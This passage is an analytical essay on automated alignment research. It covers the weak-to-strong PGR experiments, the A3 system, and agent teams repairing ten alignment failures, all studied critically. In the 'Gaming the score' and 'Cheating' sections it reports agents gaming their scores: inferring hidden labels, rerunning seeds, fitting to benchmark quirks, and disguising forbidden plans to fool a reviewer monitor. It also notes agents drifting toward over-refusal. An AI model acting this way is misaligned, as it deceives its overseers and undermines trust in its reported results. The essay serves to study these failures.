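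The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never got close to its promised share. Fortune (2024) reported that month that Leike had joined Anthropic to continue the same work, including automated alignment research.

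Nothing rejects bad alignment research as reliably as Lean rejects bad proofs, so Leike and his colleagues at Anthropic began with an alignment problem that a computer can score. The OpenAI team had set up this problem before disbanding.

### The weak-to-strong problem

Developers align chatbots partly by training them on human ratings of their answers. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of code that nobody could check, its developers would have to train it on ratings that are often wrong.

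Nobody can run that experiment yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human rater. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a much larger model on those labels. This is the strong student.
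3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{fully supervised student} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the fully supervised student gets 80%, and the student that learned from the teacher gets 75%. That student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the fully supervised student. PGR magnifies small differences in accuracy. Here, one percentage point changes the PGR by 0.05, and if the gap were 10 points instead of 20, it would change the PGR by 0.10.

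A student can do better than the teacher whose labels it learns from. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. But the student may also learn the teacher's mistakes. A student that reproduced the teacher's answers perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

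The first results were encouraging on 22 language tasks, where the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher they typically recovered only about a quarter, but a training method that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%.

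Some students improved early in training and then got worse as they began to copy the teacher's errors. Stopping training when the student did best against the correct labels raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because in the real problem nobody would have the correct labels.

They also give two reasons the analogy may be easier than the real problem. A future model that has read an enormous amount of human writing could easily imitate human errors, while today's large models may not have learned much about the errors of small ones. Today's models also saw people doing these tasks well in their training text, so the ability may be easy to elicit, whereas the training text would contain no such examples of a superhuman ability.

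Other researchers took up the problem in papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which kept the same three steps and the same measure. An automated researcher could therefore start from published work that was scored the same way.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of agents. Its authors include Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the 2023 paper.

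The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both are small enough that a training run took under two hours. The main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The test combined examples from the same sources as the training data with examples from other sources.

To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One was plain training on the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

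The scaffold then started nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6 in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Each agent received basic code for training and running models, the authors' versions of the earlier methods, and a different, vague starting direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight.

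From there the agents decided for themselves what to do. An agent would think of a method, use it to train a student, and predict labels for the test examples. The sandbox contained no correct labels for the training or test data, so the agent had to send its predictions to an outside server, which compared them with the correct labels and returned a PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked. They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a shared store, where other agents could read and build on it.

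After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls, or $22 per agent-hour. With the accuracies of 60% and 80% from the example above, the human-tuned student would score 64.6% and the agents' student 79.4%.

These two numbers are not an even comparison between agents and people. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning other researchers' methods, while the agents could start from the tuned versions and were free to invent new methods. The experiment is good evidence that agents can far outdo a week of careful tuning, but we don't know how they would compare with specialists who had spent months looking for a new method.

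### One of the discovered methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that reached 0.97. EM Posterior, which reached 0.78, treats the teacher as more reliable on some questions than on others.

It first asks the strong model, before any training, which of the two replies is better. It repeats the question with different wordings and with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the model favors each reply. It then estimates how far to trust the teacher on each example. The estimate depends on the teacher's confidence, the strength of the strong model's preference, how much that preference changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.

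Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions. Suppose the strong model's answers suggest a 70% chance that reply A is better, but the teacher chose B, and on examples like this one the teacher is right 60% of the time. The probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61,$$

so the method overrules the teacher, but only just. If the teacher were right 90% of the time on such examples, the same calculation would give A about 21%, and the teacher's choice would stand.

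The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's raw labels. Its predictions are then more accurate than the untrained model's, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, recalculates the probabilities and trains again. It does this twice. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating two unknowns, here the right answers and the teacher's error rates.

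The 0.93 method uses a check that needs no labels. A model that prefers the first of two replies should still prefer that reply when their order is swapped, and part of the training rewards the student for being both confident and consistent in this way.

The simplest of the five methods trains first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with smaller weight updates. It scored 0.68, almost three times the human baseline. One of the baseline methods already trained on confident labels, so a modest variation on it seems to have raised the score a lot. The human baseline may have been easy to beat, and the 0.68 may also be inflated, because an agent kept that result for being high.

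Several of the successful methods came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that running many experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste" (a good sense of which ideas are worth trying). That is plausible here, where a trial took a couple of hours and a server scored it automatically. It would be much less plausible if each experiment took a month to run or needed an expert to interpret it.

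The methods were also still understandable. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the methods than they would have needed to come up with them. The agents' code grew more complicated at first, but later the PGR kept rising while the complexity stayed about the same, so the agents were not just adding one trick after another.

### What the scaffold contributed

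The starting directions are the best-tested part of the scaffold. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without them, and it improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR. According to Anthropic, that team's final PGR was almost triple the human baseline, so it was below 0.69.

The second team's agents had settled on the same few ideas. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the entropy of the mix,

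$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits. If five are in one family and four in another, the figure is 0.99, and if all nine are in the same family it is zero. The entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, as its agents crowded into self-training and a few other families, and held up in the team with them. Copies of one model made similar choices here just as they did in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

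However, there was only one team of each kind, and agents that read one another's findings are not independent trials. The directions may also have helped because they were good suggestions, not only because they differed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they scored, which also casts doubt on the importance of diversity.

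The other lessons about the scaffold come from development logs and reflect Wen and colleagues' experience of trying many versions of the system. The team did not test these lessons at full scale and gives no figures for them.

In those logs, agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents without one. The workflow had each agent propose an idea, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, run the full training, analyse the results and start again. When an idea depended on a doubtful assumption, agents following these steps went straight on to a compute-heavy experiment. Agents without a workflow tended to test the assumption with a small experiment first and drop the idea if the assumption failed. Opus 4.6 apparently knew enough about research practice that the prescribed steps only hindered it, much as general roles and advice did little for capable coding agents.

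Writing a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse than giving the agents vague directions. The pool had far too many variations on self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate among models only partly corrected this. Many ideas also sounded principled but didn't work. An agent that thinks of ideas as it goes can change course after the first bad result instead of using compute on the rest of a list.

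For similar reasons, Wen and colleagues prefer to let an agent choose its next experiment instead of using an evolutionary search. A good idea can score badly because of one wrong setting. An evolutionary search may then abandon the direction, but an agent can read the training log, find the setting and run the experiment again. The Meta-Harness experiments support this, since the search for better scaffolds did much better when its agent could read full logs.

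They tried three ways of sharing findings. Two stored the findings in a remote database, which agents could query by keyword or through a more flexible search tool. The third, in which the scaffold copied all the findings into every agent's sandbox as files, worked best. Even with the flexible tool, agents mostly typed keywords, and a keyword search finds only what the searcher knows to look for. With local files, an agent could browse and come across a useful result by accident.

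The scaffold left the agents largely free to choose their methods but kept them from changing things such as the datasets, the models and the location of the correct labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents improve a metric while people set the target and decide what the results mean.

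### Gaming the score

The agents also resorted to reward hacking, of which Wen and colleagues report four kinds:

- using accidental patterns in a dataset that happened to go with the right answers
- trying many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set the chance elements of training, and building on the luckiest result
- working out hidden test labels from the scores the server returned
- running the programs in the coding task to see if they worked, when the task was to judge them with the teacher's help

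Some of these methods, such as running a program to see if it works, would be sensible in other circumstances. But the teacher stands for a person supervising something that no person can check, so we learn nothing about how to supervise it from a method that gets its answers from somewhere other than the teacher.

The human researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, although they had put a lot of work into removing exploitable patterns from the data. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still used the same hacks.

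An ordinary held-out test did not expose the shortcuts either. For mathematics and code, the test data included problems that were harder than the training data or came from a different source. High-scoring methods that relied on accidental patterns still passed, because the test data contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore used only the chat task, which was harder to exploit, for the main experiment.

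Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, but other hacks may have gone unnoticed, and the one involving random seeds differs only in degree from the ordinary practice of keeping the best score. With unlimited submissions, the agents were in effect using the test set for development, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even if no entry was hacked.

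The scores also came from correct labels. Burns and colleagues had called it cheating to use such labels to decide when to stop training, and the agents used scores based on them to choose entire methods. Using correct labels to develop a method is legitimate as long as the finished method works on new data without them. Burns and colleagues also checked against correct labels many times during development, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. With a superhuman student, there would be no correct labels from which to compute PGR, so the agents could not repeat their search on the real problem. They could only supply a method that had worked on small models.

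### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Anthropic had a further reason to want methods that transfer. Much of alignment research has no reliable score, and people may be poor judges of whether an automated researcher is doing it well. A general solution to weak-to-strong training could help train automated researchers to do such work even with imperfect supervision. Anthropic gives the example of scoping a research project.

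Wen and colleagues tested two of the top methods from the chat task on mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

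The 0.94 is perhaps the study's most impressive result, since the agents had developed the method on a different kind of task. The researchers did allow themselves to adjust settings such as the learning rate for each new dataset, though not to add or remove parts of the method, so the test wasn't completely fresh. They also used the same two small models as teacher and student throughout.

The researchers next tested EM Posterior on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best version gained half a point, which was within the noise.

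Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first stage of the method. They asked the model to choose between two replies by answering with a single letter, and its preferences were too weak to be useful. If the strong model has no preference, its 70% in the formula above becomes 50%, and the chance that the teacher was right comes out at 60%, which is just the teacher's own reliability. The method then can't correct the labels. Letting the model reason before choosing might have produced clearer preferences, but they didn't try it.

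Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The best method has apparently not been tested in production. One null result with a weaker method doesn't show that the agents' discoveries fail on large models, but the study has no example of one succeeding on them.

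Searching on small models may also have discarded good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the models were too weak for them, and Wen and colleagues think they might work on stronger ones. But larger models would make each trial slower and more expensive, and the agents' success depended on running a great many trials. For the next attempt, Wen and colleagues recommend having agents work on several datasets and domains at once, so that a trick that suits only one of them scores lower, and then testing the winning methods on datasets not used in the search.

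## Automated researchers repairing ten alignment failures

Much everyday safety work is more routine than the weak-to-strong problem. Someone notices that a model flatters its users or can be tricked, collects examples of better behaviour, retrains the model and checks that nothing else has broken. In 2026, two systems from Anthropic's research programmes used agents to do this work.

### A3, which builds the training data

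The earlier and narrower system is the Automated Alignment Agent, which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe in *A3*. It starts from one example of bad behaviour by the target model, which is the model to be repaired. A data-generation agent guesses what in the prompt caused the failure, then proposes other kinds of prompt that might also cause it, each at most two changes away from an earlier kind. For each kind, it writes 20 prompts meant to trigger the failure and 20 similar but harmless ones. After ten rounds it has 50 to 60 kinds and sets some aside for testing.

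A fine-tuning agent then chooses the training settings and the mix of triggering, harmless and ordinary examples. It trains the target model, reads the results and tries again, 30 times in all. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most 1% on capability benchmarks, and as few overcautious replies to harmless prompts as possible.

A3 reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) from 68.0% to 42.0% on a public benchmark, and raised its score on a political neutrality benchmark from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two capability tests hardly changed. On sycophancy prompts that A3 had written and set aside for testing, the failure rate was only 5.3%. The public benchmark may be harder, but the gap between 5.3% and 42.0% is a reason not to rely on a test written by the agent that also wrote the training data.

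A3 did less well on Llama-3.1-8B, which easily lost its general abilities. With the settings that suited Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning cut Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by using 85% of its training budget on ordinary data, but sycophancy then fell by only a little over 2 points.

### Five researchers and a locked paper

A3's agents choose data and settings for a fixed kind of training. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which describes a system whose agents can also invent the training method. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those researchers already know how to measure. They chose such failures partly for safety. Bowkis and colleagues worry about automated research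 that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices, and a benchmark fixed in advance leaves less to human judgement.

Each run works on one failure in one open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first survey the literature and write up each published method as a short recipe. Five automated researchers running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. Each of them repeats these steps:

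1. Read the survey, the leaderboard and its own notes on earlier attempts, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that describes the method, gives reasons to expect it to work and cites at least five related works. The scaffold locks the paper before there are any results, so the agent can't change its reasons afterwards.
3. Submit the code for review. One monitor, also running Opus 4.8, rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on text from the researcher itself or any larger model. Another monitor rejects code that doesn't match the paper.
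4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns its scores.
6. Post the result and the code to a forum that all five researchers can read.

Each round begins with an empty context, and a notes file carries over what the agent has tried. The agents know which benchmarks count towards the score but never see a test question. They submit a whole model instead of a list of answers, which prevents one of the hacks Wen and colleagues found in April, in which agents worked out hidden labels from the scores they got back. A further benchmark, the held-out test, is stored under a user account that the agents have no permission to read.

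The ban on text from larger models makes the task harder but more informative. Without it, an agent could have Claude write good answers and train the small model to imitate them, and we would learn little about how to align a model more capable than any available teacher.

### A score that requires improvement everywhere

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of headroom closed, where headroom is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one:

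$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to about 0.79 would close half of the headroom, which is the gap to a perfect score. This measure resembles PGR, except that PGR uses the score of a fully supervised model as the top of the scale.

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of headroom closed on them. With three benchmarks this is $(c_1 c_2 c_3)^{1/3}$, where $c_i$ is the fraction closed on benchmark $i$. A method that closes 0.5 on all three scores 0.5, while one that closes 0.9, 0.6 and 0 scores 0, although both have the same ordinary average. The evaluator also gives a zero if any benchmark gets worse.

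Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this requirement by having a team work on a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the headroom on one and lowered performance on the other (−11.9%), so it was fitted to the quirks of one test. In a larger version of the experiment with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests), three teams each improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods' average change on three unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

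### Results on the ten failures

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom. The table shows these scores, taken from the earlier version of the paper, beside the highest score of any idea from the human researchers. The human researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and their column includes ideas that failed the check on general capability.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Agents' best method | Best human idea |
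|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows is false when pressured | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | none submitted |
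| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | none submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | none submitted |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% | 12% |

A method with a low total can perform very differently across benchmarks. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of feedback and 33.3% on a test of social sycophancy. The geometric mean was 26%, so the method must have closed less than 10% on the remaining benchmark, which tests how the model answers questions.

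For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. This result is stronger evidence when the held-out test differed more from the tasks the agents had worked on. For prompt injection, the agents had worked on short text tasks, and the held-out test used an agent with tools. For power seeking, the test was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on. Every held-out test probed the same underlying cause as the benchmarks the agents could see, so a repair for lying under pressure, for example, could pass without helping a model that lies because it is instructed to.

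Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains on the held-out tests carried over. The largest had 14 billion parameters. For this experiment and the audits below, they chose the method with the best held-out score from the leading methods for each failure. Because the held-out scores were used to choose the methods, the audits are cleaner evidence.

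The audits used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents situations to provoke a failure and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. That is 28% of the way to a perfect 1, although the same method had closed 82% of the headroom on the deception benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, but someone who had seen only the benchmark result would have expected the model to deceive less in the audits.

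The audits also suggest that much of the effort to move up the leaderboard was unnecessary. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5, and the methods ranked above it gained only another 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues audited just four methods for each of these two failures, and they don't claim that the gains level off. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the last few points of a benchmark score as extra safety.

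### What the capability check let through

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so the evaluator also tested every method on general knowledge, math and instruction-following. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities." The paper's current version makes the weaker claim that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities, and its appendix shows some degradation.

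Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the failures. The math score fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking repair and 5 for the social-bias repair. Knowledge scores mostly held up.

These methods passed because the check was lenient. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model. With 200 test questions, that takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The usual test for a difference between two scores detects smaller drops. If both scores have the same standard error $e$, the intervals separate only when the drop exceeds $2 \times 1.96e$, whereas the usual test needs a drop of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.96e$, or about 8 to 9 points here. The methods with the five largest drops in instruction-following would probably all have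 failed that test.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Scores dropped in all ten cases, which makes even the smaller drops hard to attribute to chance, although the results aren't fully independent because some of the failures share a target model and its baseline score. A repaired model that follows noticeably fewer instructions might not be worth releasing.

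### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers to see what people would propose. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, under the same rules as the agents, and they submitted 30 ideas. For each idea, Chen and colleagues implemented it, trained the target model three times and scored the results.

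The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. That average includes two failures where every human idea scored zero, and the agents beat that score immediately on one of them. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours.

The people had one attempt each and never saw a result. This was a severe handicap because the scoring rule gives zero to an idea that improves two benchmarks but slightly worsens another. An agent with that result would see which benchmark had got worse and could revise its idea in the next round. Some of the human ideas that scored zero may have been good ones that needed one correction.

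The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly luck. As a rough estimate, a model that scores about 50% on a 200-question benchmark has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is 7% of the headroom if the baseline was also about 50%. Averaging four such benchmarks halves the error to 3.5% of the headroom. The top scorer among 150 equally good methods would then score too high by about 9% of the headroom. Luck of that size could explain much of the agents' lead on deception but hardly any of their lead on jailbreaks.

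One of Anthropic's charts makes the contrast on deception look larger than it was. It compares 85% for the agents with 20% for six human ideas, but the 85% is an average of only the best of many attempts in each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%.

That idea was also much like the agents' winning method. Gemma-2-2B, the target model, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia but may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for the answer they want to hear. Both methods record the model's answer to a neutrally worded question and train it to give the same answer under pressure. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict whatever the user adds. The agents' method prevents this with pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a false statement and the other a true one. The model has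 to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it must tell them apart to succeed. The human idea included a similar control but involved more effort to find the prompts on which the model actually gave in.

A fairer comparison would let people iterate too, though it would be expensive. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, so an idea could cost up to $1,200. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, or $960 for five agents over 48 hours, before the cost of the GPUs. For the price of one untested human idea, a lab can pay for most or all of an agent search that tests 150 ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. Their results support using agents to find methods, but nobody in the study tried refining what the agents found.

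### What helped the agents search

Chen and colleagues also started thirty of the agents' runs from a human idea and thirty without one, and the two groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, the five agents in a team each started from a different human idea. The team explored more widely at first, but it lost that advantage within about 20 methods and finished no higher. This is better evidence than the April experiment, which compared only one pair of teams and seemed to show that varied starting directions help. All the agents began by reading a survey of human research, so the results don't show that they can do without it.

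The agents also stayed close to that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When a judge model approved only unusual proposals, the agents produced more original methods, and these scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audits, the more original method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

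To find out which parts of the scaffold mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts removed and compared the best results from the first 150 methods:

| Set-up | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No forum, so agents can't see one another's results | 17.1% |
| No internet, with a literature review prepared in advance | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

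Removing the forum lowered the score by about 6 points, and removing the literature review lowered it by nearly 9. Removing internet access raised it by 6, which is presumably luck. But each set-up in this comparison ran only once, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a set-up, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. The experiment therefore can't show which parts are worth keeping, though it's plausible that shared results and a good survey both help.

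Restricting the training methods made a larger difference. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training A3 relies on, closed 4.5% of the headroom on sycophancy, even with a free choice of data. Chen and colleagues then also allowed a technique that penalises the model for departing from the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The copy can be given the question without the user's opinion, so the model learns to answer as if the opinion weren't there. Agents closed 18.7% of the headroom with this addition and 26.4% with no restrictions. These were single runs too, but the 22-point gap between the most and least restricted agents is much wider than any in the table above. The result may not hold for other models, since A3 substantially reduced sycophancy in a model more than three times as large using only supervised fine-tuning.

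### Ten failures at once

Repairing one failure can cause another. The main experiment would not have caught this, because each run measured only the failure it was trying to repair. In two further experiments, teams of twelve agents spent a week working on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The list overlapped with the original ten but also included self-harm and child safety, among others. The target models were much larger, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and each agent had eight GPUs. The agents were now optimising the results of Petri audits directly.

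The average audit score improved from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. All ten behaviours improved in both models, so fixing one didn't require giving up another, but the fixes did conflict with helpfulness. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100 on the combined measure, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected method made the model refuse more harmless requests, as did 68 of the other 72 rejected submissions. An agent told to make a model safer will often find that the easiest way is to make it refuse more, and here only a check designed to catch this stopped it. The check on instruction-following in the main experiment was much less strict.

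Chen and colleagues then tested the case that matters most for the original hope of automated alignment, a model aligning its own successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To limit the resources each trial used, the agent could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap in the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

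This is the most striking result in the study, and a clear advance on April, when a method that agents had discovered on small models had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4. But the two percentages are less comparable than they look. The agent chose its solution by its score on the same audit that produced the 65%, whereas Anthropic's production training has to cover far more than ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repairs survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. For the same reasons, Anthropic's statement that the solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure is weak evidence of how much of that procedure the company could leave out.

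Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it repaired. It scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the other model scored 158. The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce useful alignment data for another of about the same ability, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a far more capable successor, which is the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team was set up to solve.

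### Cheating

After the main runs, Chen and colleagues had models read the full record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, to look for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, some of which also involved the other kinds of cheating, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get the reviewer to approve it.

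Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The re-submissions are fairly mild, but the attempts to mislead the reviewer are more worrying, even though they failed, because the reviewer is there to catch such attempts.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%. The monitors found these cases largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not. The final check on each suspicious case also used Opus 4.8, the same model as the automated researchers, so it may share their blind spots.

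People may not do much better at reading these records. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes with dense, jargon-filled descriptions. People who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. They also found it hard to predict which runs would go smoothly and which would have agents cheating openly once told to raise a score.

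## Alignment research that has no score

Someone who misunderstands an automated researcher's logs can still look at its score. Both of Anthropic's studies used a server or a set of benchmarks to determine whether a method worked.

A lot of alignment research has no such score. A threat model describes how an AI system could cause harm, and often nobody has built the system yet. A new concept may take years to prove useful. A safety case argues that a system is safe enough to release, and the only complete test of the argument is to release the system. For all of these, someone has to read the work and decide whether it's good.

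Scored research also starts with this kind of judgement. Before agents could raise the PGR, Burns and colleagues had to invent the measure and decide that their analogy was worth studying, which no benchmark could have shown.

### Carlsmith on evaluation

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, analyses the difficulty in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), Leike's term for AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence directly could also build the MVP and use it to speed up the remaining work. He then asks how the plan could fail even if the models are capable enough and aren't trying to undermine it.

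The failure he examines most closely is that people can't tell good alignment research from bad. If developers can tell the difference, they may train a model on their judgments, or simply try different set-ups and keep what works. Otherwise, they may end up with a model that tells them what they already believe, a model that games the evaluation, or research they don't know how to judge.

How serious this is depends on the research. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, researchers can judge results by a metric such as PGR. In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can check their answers with further experiments or mathematics. Most of physics and biology is like this, and he thinks a lot of alignment research is too. In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no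 later result shows whether they were right. His examples include philosophy, futurism, threat models, safety cases and plans for aligning systems that nobody can test yet. Experts in these subjects disagree widely and for a long time, so he has much less confidence in human evaluation there.

Carlsmith argues that people who can recognise good research by a human may not be able to recognise it when a model wrote it, because reviewers rely on more than the text. They usually have reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence of that with a model, so they have to examine its work more closely.

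He suggests several ways to make evaluation easier. Models can help people evaluate research by splitting the task into smaller questions or by arguing for and against a conclusion. Researchers can study how models behave on tasks that people can check, and learn to predict their behavior on tasks that people can't. Interpretability tools may help with this. Companies that want to automate drug discovery or business strategy face much the same problem, so they have a financial reason to help solve it, although they may not do so in time.

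Carlsmith mainly recommends that developers automate empirical alignment research first, since people can evaluate it fairly well. The automated researchers would then run a great many experiments on methods of evaluation, and the best methods would help people judge automated conceptual research. This works only if developers can get that far without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, but he concedes that the argument for trusting an alignment MVP would itself be partly conceptual.

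### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less optimistic about empirical alignment research. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. A task without a clear standard can still be easy to supervise. For example, nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people agree when they see one. It is much harder to judge how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. Alignment research depends heavily on such judgements, because researchers can't safely test a dangerous system by giving it the chance to do harm. Instead, they infer how it would behave from honesty tests or from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

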